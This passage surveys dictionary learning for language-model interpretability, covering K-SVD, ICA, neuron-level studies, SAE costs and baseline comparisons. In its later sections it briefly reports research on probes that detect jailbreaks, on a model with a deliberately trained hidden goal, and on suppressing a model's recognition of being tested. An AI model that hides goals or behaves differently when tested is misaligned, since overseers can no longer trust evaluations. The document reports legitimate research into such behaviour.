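The similarity between models of the same size was 0.56 to 0.59 when the labels from all layers were pooled. At that similarity, two lists of equal length would share about 72 to 74% of their labels. That is high for separately trained networks, but some of the overlap probably comes from the text. If every model is given the same passages in the same order, the first appearance of an unusual word is likely to exceed the threshold in all of them.

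Leask and colleagues cite matching pursuit, K-SVD, FISTA and LISTA, and write that ITDA has more in common with such methods than with SAEs, so they clearly acknowledge that its encoder is borrowed. They cite nothing on dictionary selection, archetypal analysis or coresets. Using data points as atoms predates ITDA, but the dictionary selection methods described above don't include its threshold rule or its comparison of models by label, so ITDA is more than a renamed old method. Unlike ITDA, the older greedy selection methods compare all the candidates before each choice, so apart from ties, their results don't depend on the order in which the candidates arrive.

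## K-SVD and ICA tried again on language models

Before choosing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried several established dictionary learning algorithms. They preferred SAEs because these scale easily to very large datasets, and because the older iterative methods might be "too strong", finding features that the network cannot access. Other researchers have since returned to two older methods, K-SVD and ICA, and found that both do about as well as SAEs on many standard tests. In late 2026, studies of individual neurons raised a more basic doubt about whether some parts of a language model need a learned dictionary at all.

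### The case against the older algorithms

In 2023, scale was a good reason not to use K-SVD. Valentin and colleagues report that earlier implementations had handled only tens of thousands of samples with hundreds of dimensions. Bricken's group trained on 8 billion activations and found that more data made the atoms look sharper and easier to interpret.

A stronger method than an SAE may recover features that the network itself can't read. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, and a network doesn't solve that problem between one layer and the next. An SAE encoder is built much like a layer of the language model, so if an SAE can read a feature, the network plausibly can too. In the earlier three-colour example, a stronger method could recover the full strengths of red and green together, but the network's next layer could not simply read them off.

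This argument is strong against codes but much weaker against atoms, because researchers could learn the atoms with a strong method and then check whether a linear map and a ReLU can predict each atom's strength. Later layers of the network may also correct what one pass gets wrong. And a weak encoder doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the encoder finds, since SAEs produce explainable atoms even on networks with random weights. O'Neill and colleagues got more interpretable atoms from a stronger encoder, though only on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

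Bricken and colleagues also mention that the standard methods overfitted. That is plausible, because an algorithm that searches for each activation's code separately can fit noise more easily than one that must use the same encoder for all of them.

### How K-SVD learns a dictionary

K-SVD alternates between computing codes and improving atoms:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a code with at most k active atoms for every activation, usually by a form of matching pursuit.
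2. Pick one atom dⱼ and collect the activations whose codes use it.
3. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from those activations. The remainders are what dⱼ has to explain.
4. Replace dⱼ with the direction that best fits the remainders, and update its strengths to match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every atom, then return to step 1.

Suppose two activations use the atom (1, 0), and their remainders are (2, 1) and (1, 2). With strengths of 2 and 1, the atom leaves a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The best single direction, (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 2.12 on both activations, lowers the error to 1. In general, the best direction is the first singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the remainders. K-SVD is named after the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds this vector.

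Step 4 can never raise the error, because the old atom and strengths are among the options. Updating only the activations that already use the atom also keeps the codes sparse. Step 1 may raise the error, since a greedy search can return a worse code than the one it replaces.

In a Stanford blog post, Valentin's group describes K-SVD as a generalization of k-means. If every activation had to use exactly one atom at strength 1, the best atom in step 4 would be the average of the activations that use it, which is the k-means update.

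### From 30 days to 8 minutes

The original K-SVD algorithm is slow because it updates the atoms one at a time and computes an SVD for each. DB-KSVD, which Valentin and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes four main changes. The first is the matching pursuit shortcut described earlier, which computes the inner products between atoms once for all activations.

The second is to compute only the first singular vector, since K-SVD discards the rest. If E is the matrix of remainders, this vector is also the main eigenvector of EEᵀ. In the example above,

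EEᵀ = [5 4; 4 5],

whose main eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71). This matrix has as many rows and columns as the activations have dimensions, so it would still be 2 × 2 with a million remainders. An iterative method can then find the eigenvector at a cost that doesn't grow with the number of activations, although forming the matrix still does.

Third, DB-KSVD updates atoms in batches, giving each processor thread one atom and sharing the results before starting the next batch. This is a compromise, since according to the 2006 K-SVD paper, updating all the atoms from the same old dictionary could harm convergence. With 128 threads, batching hardly slowed convergence. Fourth, each iteration uses a fresh batch of activations instead of the whole dataset. "DB" stands for "double-batch", after the batches of atoms and of activations.

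For Gemma-2-2B, Valentin and colleagues ran DB-KSVD for 40 iterations of 65,536 activations each, about 2.6 million in total. They estimated from smaller problems that the original K-SVD algorithm, with 4,096 atoms and 20 active per token, would need about 65,000 seconds per iteration, or 30 days for all 40. DB-KSVD took about 5.5 seconds per iteration in the fastest trial and about 8 minutes for a full run. This was its most favourable setting, and with 80 active atoms an iteration took 338 seconds, so 40 would take nearly four hours. That is still over 400 times faster than the estimate for the original.

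At the fastest rate, DB-KSVD could process 8 billion activations in about eight days on the same machine, not counting the time needed to produce and load them. Scale alone therefore no longer rules out K-SVD, at least for dictionaries of this size.

The 2.6 million activations may still be too few. Valentin and colleagues stopped there because reconstruction had levelled off after about 1.3 million. But reconstruction depends mostly on common features, so this is weak evidence that more data would not help with rare ones. A feature active on one token in a million would appear two or three times in their data and about 8,000 times in a dataset the size of Bricken's.

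### DB-KSVD on the standard tests

Valentin and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries with six metrics from SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms:

| Metric | What it measures | DB-KSVD compared with standard ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations | Better |
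| Automated interpretability | How well a written explanation predicts when an atom is active | Not better |
| Absorption | Whether specific atoms take over cases that belong to a general one | Better |
| Sparse probing | How well a few atoms predict a known concept | Better in all but one case |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue | Better |
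| Attribute-value entanglement (RAVEL) | Whether editing atoms changes one attribute of an entity without changing others | Better |

DB-KSVD was generally competitive with newer SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, except on automated interpretability. Results on Pythia-160M followed similar trends, but there were no SAE scores on RAVEL to compare with.

The weaker explanations may be due to coherence, since many of the 4,096 atoms were nearly parallel to another atom. Valentin and colleagues tried fitting the atoms in nested groups, as Matryoshka SAEs do. This lowered the coherence and improved interpretability and absorption, but scores for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal fell slightly. With 16,384 atoms, the plain DB-KSVD dictionaries were already fairly incoherent, and the nested groups no longer improved interpretability much. Both results are consistent with coherence being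 the problem, though the researchers could not tell whether lower coherence helps by improving the atoms or by making the codes easier to compute.

Negative strengths are another possible cause. DB-KSVD allows them, so one atom can stand for two things, depending on the sign of its strength. In tests on the DINOv2 vision models, about half of DB-KSVD's strengths were negative, compared with about 5% of the SAE's. The researchers flipped atoms whose strengths were mostly negative before explaining them, and DB-KSVD then scored slightly higher than the SAE on interpretability.

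The vision tests used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries, so they compared the atoms without the SAE's encoder. On the larger vision model, with 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and the SAE explained 79.4%. The SAE's atoms were better at picking out single image categories. A classifier using one atom per category was 93.2% accurate with the SAE and 89.3% with DB-KSVD, and the gap narrowed when the classifier could use more atoms.

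### What similar scores mean

Valentin and colleagues suggest that DB-KSVD and SAEs may score alike, despite being such different methods, because both are close to the theoretical limit. That can't be true of every metric. With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD did much better on absorption than almost all the SAEs, so those SAEs were not at the limit. DB-KSVD was not at the limit on automated interpretability with 4,096 atoms, since SAEs scored higher there.

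Even when the two methods' scores match, the limit on their scores may come from their shared objective rather than from the data. Both look for sparse combinations of atoms that reconstruct the activations, so both could prefer the absorbed "dog" atom from the earlier example to the true one.

The metrics may also be too coarse to separate a good dictionary from a mediocre one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) likens interpretability results on networks with random weights to a brain-imaging study that found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because it had not corrected for testing many locations at once. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For example, DB-KSVD could be run on a randomly initialized Gemma. If the resulting dictionary scored nearly as well on some metric as the one from the trained model,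 a tie between methods on that metric would be weak evidence that their dictionaries are equally good.

Comparing the atoms would also help, since they would match one-to-one if K-SVD and an SAE had both found the true dictionary. Running both methods on artificial data with known features, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, would be a more direct test.

### Rotating factors to a simple structure

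Psychologists encountered the rotation ambiguity of dictionary learning long before ICA existed. In factor analysis, a few hidden factors explain people's scores on many tests, and the loadings measure how much each test depends on each factor. Rotating the factors and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the fit unchanged. In the 1930s and 1940s, L. L. Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with a "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few factors.

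Kaiser turned this idea into a formula in 1958. His varimax method rotates the factors to maximize

Σⱼ [(1/p) Σᵢ ℓᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ ℓᵢⱼ²)²],

where ℓᵢⱼ is the loading of test i on factor j and p is the number of tests. This is the variance of the squared loadings, summed over factors, and it is large when the loadings are either big or close to zero. Suppose two tests have loadings (0.71, 0.71) and two have (0.71, −0.71). Every squared loading is 0.5, so the criterion is 0. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives (1, 0) for the first two tests and (0, 1) for the others, apart from signs, and raises the criterion to 0.5.

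We can apply the same formula to the strengths of the factors instead of their loadings. If we first rescale the data so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, its second term is the same for every rotation. Varimax then maximizes the average fourth power of the strengths, which is the same as maximizing their total kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and is a standard measure of non-Gaussianity in ICA.

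For sparse data, ICA and varimax share a criterion but usually apply it to different matrices. In dictionary learning terms, varimax selects for atoms that involve few coordinates, while ICA selects for codes that are usually near zero and occasionally large. ICA is also backed by Comon's theorem, which gives conditions under which the rotation it finds is the true one.

### How FastICA finds the rotation

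FastICA, published by Hyvärinen in 1999, works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation.
2. Whiten the data by rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1.
3. Start with random perpendicular directions of length 1. Update each direction w by computing, over all whitened activations y, the average of y g(w·y) minus w times the average of g′(w·y).
4. Make the directions perpendicular and of length 1 again, and repeat step 3 until they stop moving.

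The function g determines how the method measures non-Gaussianity. With g(u) = u³, the measure is kurtosis. If the sources are independent and have the same kurtosis, each step cubes the coordinates of w along the true source directions, and step 4 rescales the result. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), w moves to (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.075), and by the third step it is almost exactly (1, 0). If the sources are Gaussian, the update gives zero, because no rotation is better than any other.

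The result gives every activation a score on every component, positive or negative. The scores are often small but seldom exactly zero.

### Making ICA work on activations

Cunningham and colleagues used FastICA as a baseline for SAEs in 2023. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that this comparison underestimated ICA because it relied on a standard CPU implementation that often fails to converge on language model activations. A few activations have much larger norms than the rest and can dominate the fit. FastICA also normally stops only when every component has converged, so a few slow or oscillating components can keep the whole layer from converging.

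Liu and Han run FastICA on a GPU and add three fixes:

- They scale every activation to length 1 before centring and whitening.
- If the strict stopping rule fails, they accept a layer once 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
- If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

They tested the first two on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with a million activations per layer:

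| Activations | Layers accepted, strict rule | Layers accepted, with the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

Scaling accounts for most of the improvement. The increase from 8 to 10 layers comes from accepting a less complete fit, not from better convergence. The benefit of scaling also varied with sample size. With 100,000 activations, the strict rule accepted 7 layers with or without scaling.

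Scaling divides all the strengths in an activation's code by the same number. The code stays sparse, but strengths that were independent become dependent on each other, so Comon's theorem no longer applies exactly. This matters less if we use ICA to search for unusual directions, which is how Liu and Han present it.

### What the components look like

As expected, the ICA components were much more non-Gaussian than random directions in all three models tested (GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). SAE atoms were also more non-Gaussian than random directions, which is more informative because SAE training does not optimize for non-Gaussianity. The two methods therefore seem to pick up some of the same structure.

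Liu and Han labelled 150 randomly chosen components by hand and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert wrote new sentences to test each of those labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported. One component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.4 on "after" in "after I finished my homework" and only −1.0 when "when" replaced "after". The second score is small but not zero, so deciding when a component is active requires a cut-off. The audit shows that people can interpret ICA components, but it did not test whether they are easier to interpret than SAE atoms, which it did not include.

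Some components follow a topic across several words. In a sentence about visiting a bank, one component stayed active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE atoms tended to peak on single words. But the most non-Gaussian components usually needed the least context. Maximizing non-Gaussianity may therefore favour narrow patterns, such as particular words, over broad ones.

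The directions overlap only partly with those of SAEs. Among the audited components from Gemma-2-2B, the median cosine with the nearest SAE atom was 0.43. This is well above the 0.09 or so expected for random directions, but many components have no close counterpart in the SAE.

### Where ICA wins and where SAEs remain better

Liu and Han used two SAEBench tests. In one, sparse probing, they trained classifiers on a few components at a time, using eight text datasets and two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, the method that uses stored activations as atoms. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ICA also outperformed Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, so having fewer components doesn't fully explain its strong results.

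Targeted probe perturbation measures how selectively a few components control a concept. If the concept is world news, the test trains a classifier for each news category, sets the N components most associated with world news to zero, and checks whether only the world news classifier gets worse. ICA was compared only with SAEs on this test. It did better when N was small or moderate, but SAEs caught up and sometimes did better for larger N.

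Dictionary size probably explains part of this. A large SAE can split world news into dozens of narrow atoms, so removing a few leaves most of the concept intact. Each ICA component covers more, but removing many of them soon damages other concepts. Testing the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries on this task too would show how much of ICA's advantage comes from size. Liu and Han also cite a 2026 audit by Chanin that found this metric sensitive to its settings, and they caution against relying on it alone.

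SAEs remain the better choice for a detailed inventory of features. Standard ICA can return at most 2,304 components for Gemma-2-2B, one per dimension, and fewer at some layers because of convergence problems, while public SAEs have at least 16,000 atoms. SAE codes are also truly sparse, so a user can list the few atoms that rebuild an activation. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer that can help decide where an SAE is worth training.

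### Neurons with one main job

ICA and K-SVD look for meaningful directions that may not line up with any neuron. If individual neurons were already interpretable, a layer's activations would have a simple structure along the neurons' own axes, without any rotation. This is possible in the MLP blocks of a transformer because each neuron computes one number and passes it through its own nonlinear function, which makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions. Each neuron then adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer.

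*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative strengths separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Older estimates were far lower. For example, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

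Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that first detect one pattern and then come to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Bricken and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Their example has four equally common inputs, each with its own correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

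Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how far down the range of strengths one looks. The low end of that range matters because superposition would show up partly as weak interference from other features. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage by *Media Monitor* (2026).

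In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weak strengths matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few specialized sets of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the strengths to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one dominant role, although some are polysemantic.

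Other models need a larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The 7.8% also excludes a set of always-on neurons that Tigges and colleagues left untouched.

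In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two apparently unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

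The 1% is a share of cases, not neurons, so a neuron that contributed one concept in legal text and an unrelated one in recipes would pass this test as long as it never contributed both at once. The result supports Cammarata's view but does not confirm the 90% estimate.

### Whether dictionaries still need more atoms than dimensions

These findings mainly weaken the case for overcomplete dictionaries inside MLP blocks, where Bricken and colleagues first applied theirs. If most neurons in a layer serve a single function, researchers can study them directly and avoid the identifiability and stability problems of dictionary learning. Practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that individual neurons in open models could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less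 well than trained classifiers.

Liu and Han ran ICA on the residual stream. Unlike the MLP neurons, the residual stream has no nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, so nothing comparable ties its features to its axes. It also carries the output of every layer. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 MLP neurons (3,072 in each of 12 layers) write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, their output vectors could not all be orthogonal. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream for this kind of reason, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise.

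The neurons' output vectors also form an overcomplete dictionary, which researchers can read from the network instead of learning. Apart from the token embeddings, the attention layers and constant terms, GPT-2's residual stream is exactly the sum of these vectors weighted by the neurons' activations, which researchers can also read from the network. But these activations may be far from sparse, as the counts from inneratom-ai suggest, and a single concept can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

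A learned dictionary is still useful if it combines groups of neurons that act together into fewer, more meaningful atoms. Comparing its atoms with the neurons' output vectors would help show whether it does. If most atoms matched single neurons, training would have rediscovered vectors already in the model's weights, whereas if they matched combinations of such neurons, the dictionary would have found structure that no single neuron shows.

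## What the repetition cost and what it gained

Researchers who repeat older work may take longer to fix a problem that already has a known solution, use computing time on work they could have avoided, or reach a wrong conclusion that an older check would have prevented. We can measure how long a fix took, how much compute a project used and how well a method scored, but estimating how much researchers would have saved by knowing the older work always involves some guesswork.

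### Long gaps but short delays

The table compares five cases from earlier sections. The last column measures time from December 2022, when the Conjecture group published its first SAE results, because nobody could have fixed a problem with these SAEs before anyone used them.

| Topic | Older result | In interpretability | Did the old answer carry over unchanged? | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
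| L1 shrinkage | 1996 | 2024 | The diagnosis did, but the remedy had to fit a one-pass encoder | 16 months |
| One-pass encoding | 1993 (matching pursuit), 2010 (LISTA) | 2024 | No, because better codes don't correct wrong atoms | About 2 years |
| Instability | 2003 (ICASSO), 2004 (consensus NMF) | 2025 | Some of the measures did, but they don't make overcomplete dictionaries stable | About 2 years |
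| Relaxed archetypes | 2012 to 2019 | 2025 | Nearly; a 2017 method penalizes distance from the hull instead of limiting it | None |
| k-means subsets | 2019 (coresets for archetypal analysis) | 2025 | No, because the guarantee is empty at this scale | None |

Shrinkage is the clearest case of delay. Tibshirani's 1996 paper was 28 years old when Wright and Sharkey described feature suppression, but the field had used SAEs for only 16 months when the first new design to address it appeared. Researchers fixed the problem within months of noticing it, so knowing Tibshirani's result might have saved most of those 16 months.

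An earlier warning about instability would have helped less. Researchers might have compared runs sooner and been more careful about treating one dictionary as the list of a model's features, but the runs would still have disagreed. The last two rows show no delay because Fel and colleagues met each problem and proposed their own solution in the same paper.

### What Gemma Scope cost, and what a cheaper method could have saved

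The best public figures on the cost of SAEs come from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*. Their team at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter version. The project involved:

- more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity
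- more than 30 million atoms, many of which probably overlap
- 4 to 16 billion tokens of text per SAE
- about 20 pebibytes of stored activations
- over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3

Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 atoms. At that speed, training one SAE on 8 billion activations takes about a day. Storing those activations for a single place in the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again.

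Liu and Han cite these figures as a reason to try ICA first. Their ICA fits used one million activations per layer, 4,000 to 16,000 times fewer than a Gemma Scope SAE. A million activations from the 9-billion-parameter model would take only about 13 gibibytes. If a quick ICA fit had shown that half the layers were not worth training an SAE on, skipping them would have saved roughly half the compute and storage.

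However, leaving out layers to make that saving would probably not have suited this project, because Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs on every layer so that other researchers could trace a computation through the whole model. The savings are much larger for someone who wants to study one concept in one layer and might not need an SAE at all.

The methods that need less compute were also not ready in 2024. The fast version of K-SVD appeared in 2025, and the fixes that made ICA converge on most layers appeared in 2026, so a team would have had to develop them first. It is therefore unclear how much of Gemma Scope's well-documented compute use was avoidable, and the amount could be close to zero. The release also saved compute elsewhere, because anyone who downloads an SAE avoids training one.

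### Good scores on random networks

The study of random networks by Heap and colleagues is the best example of a check that could have prevented a wrong conclusion. They randomized language models from the Pythia family in three ways:

- They used the weights from before training.
- They replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- They did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

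As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They trained a TopK SAE on each version and scored explanations of 100 atoms per SAE. To score an explanation, a language model reads it with a text in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the atom was active on the marked tokens. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

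A random network can give explainable atoms because language is already sparse, in the sense that any particular word is rare. Suppose the network's input is x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has different atoms but exactly the same sparse code. An SAE can recover an atom of WD that responds to one word, and the explanation "responds to this word" will be correct. But it describes the text more than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

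Researchers in neighbouring fields had asked for such controls years earlier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier, on networks with random weights. A closer precedent is the work on probes, which are small classifiers that read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Zhang and Bowman compared probes on trained and untrained language models in 2018. A year later, Hewitt and Liang proposed testing whether a probe can also learn labels assigned to words at random. If it can, high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

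Interpretability researchers knew about this check. Bricken and colleagues ran it in 2023 on a one-layer model, and their scores did separate the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smaller models than in the larger ones. The error was therefore relying on the scores for large models without repeating the check on them. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average explanation score cannot establish that SAEs learn something from training, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

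Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that this average can also mislead because it usually gives every atom the same weight, however often the atom is active. If 99 out of 100 atoms have good explanations but the last one accounts for half of all activity, the average is 99%, even though half of the SAE's activity is unexplained. They suggest weighting each atom by its frequency.

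Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four current SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The older identifiability theory allows for such a gap, but an experiment was needed to measure it.

### Simple baselines against SAEs

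In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. One task was detecting the concept in a text, and the other was steering, or changing the model's activations so that its answer includes the concept.

One baseline, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The vector can be used for both detection and steering. Another baseline, LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights. The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

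| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, atom chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, atom chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show that the SAEs' poor detection came largely from their labels. The concepts were taken from automatic descriptions of SAE atoms, so the atom with the matching label should have been a good detector. Using labelled examples to choose the atom instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually did contain a useful atom. This score was still barely higher than that of a classifier that only counts words. Better labels did not improve steering, though the SAEs steered better than linear probes did.

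Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled atoms using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own questions. For each atom, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a tag that matched this pattern. They removed atoms that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these atoms did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench, although prompting was still better.

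The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. The forum tags were probably easier targets, since prompting also did better on them than on AxBench's concepts. But Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering with SAEs now got the concept into the model's answers almost as well as prompting did, whereas with the published labels it had done much worse. This supports Wu and colleagues' suggestion that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of bad labels.

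Results for probes were no more encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs in conditions where interpretable atoms ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods and choosing the best for each task brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), the same researchers write that they were "initially tricked" by promising results, which disappeared whenever they found a strong enough baseline.

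### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful requests, a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on others, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). If SAE atoms match the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

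Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE atom could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 atoms fitted it well but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the SAEs were losing information the task needed.

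SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end. But the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing its own results and those of other groups, including Wu and colleagues. It kept SAEs as a tool, but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. It also asked whether dictionary learning or clustering methods that need less compute might do much the same job, a question that the later work on K-SVD and ICA partly answers.

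In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and described "significant tactical errors" in the team's SAE research during 2024. It attributed the slow progress to the choice of metric. The team had tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing how low it had to be for the SAEs to be useful. The team now believes it would have learned faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. This judgement is informed by the team's own experience, but it is still a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

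The post doesn't attribute the slow progress to unread literature, and older algorithms probably wouldn't have prevented the disappointment. K-SVD and ICA score about as well as SAEs on many standard tests, so adopting them in 2023 might have led to similar results sooner and with fewer resources. The older work would have been more useful as a warning about evaluation, because its uniqueness theorems show that a good fit alone doesn't identify the right dictionary.

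Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a broader collection of SAEs and related tools, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but confirmed that fundamental research on them remained a low priority. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* opposes the wider retreat from trying to understand networks completely. It argues that researchers are still finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a network does, and that a full understanding makes it easier to work out what is going on. Its main example is work on sparse circuits, so it defends the goal of complete understanding more than it defends SAEs.

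### What researchers gained

Scale was the most obvious gain, and working with billions of activations took engineering that the sparse coding papers of the 1990s did not provide. To train one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without waiting for data, Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk. They built servers that let several training runs share the same stream of activations.

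Researchers could also test atoms in a way that dictionary learning on images does not allow. Changing an atom's strength in the code for a photograph changes only the photograph. In a language model, the rest of the network responds to the change. The usual method sets the strength of atom j to a chosen value α, decodes the new code, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, so the new activation is

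x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ.

If steering the model with an atom makes it start writing about baseball, that is direct evidence that the atom's direction influences that topic. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their atoms steered the model almost as well when they skipped the step that measured each atom's effect on the output. Atoms chosen only because they were active on a topic could therefore often cause the model to write about it, which correlation alone does not guarantee.

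SAEs have also helped researchers find things they were not looking for. Google DeepMind credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, that models plan ahead, and that one model had a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into it. But it recommends simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. Anthropic, for example, wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing when it was being tested. Of the methods it tried, including SAEs, the best was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

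Shared SAEs made it easier for outsiders to contribute. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, could run most of their experiments within 24 hours on a machine with one high-end graphics processor. Wu and colleagues, at Stanford, used Gemma Scope's SAEs to build the benchmark on which those SAEs did badly. No one has measured how many people entered the field because of SAEs, or what they would have worked on instead.

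### When restating an idea is productive

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper accused interpretability researchers of reinventing and renaming existing ideas. One of his examples was superposition, which he considered largely the same as "entanglement", a subject other machine learning researchers had studied for about a decade. Several people defended the practice in their replies.

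One respondent argued that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that this can be useful because separate names can keep different interpretations apart, even if the mathematics is identical. They also argued that anyone alleging repetition needs to cite an older paper that makes the same points with similar experiments. Another replied that people don't automatically see everything that follows from what they know, so a new way of describing a problem can be a shortcut. Working out a result again also teaches people how to find such results. Casper agreed that restating an idea can be productive, but thought that the new terms around superposition had mostly caused confusion and isolation.

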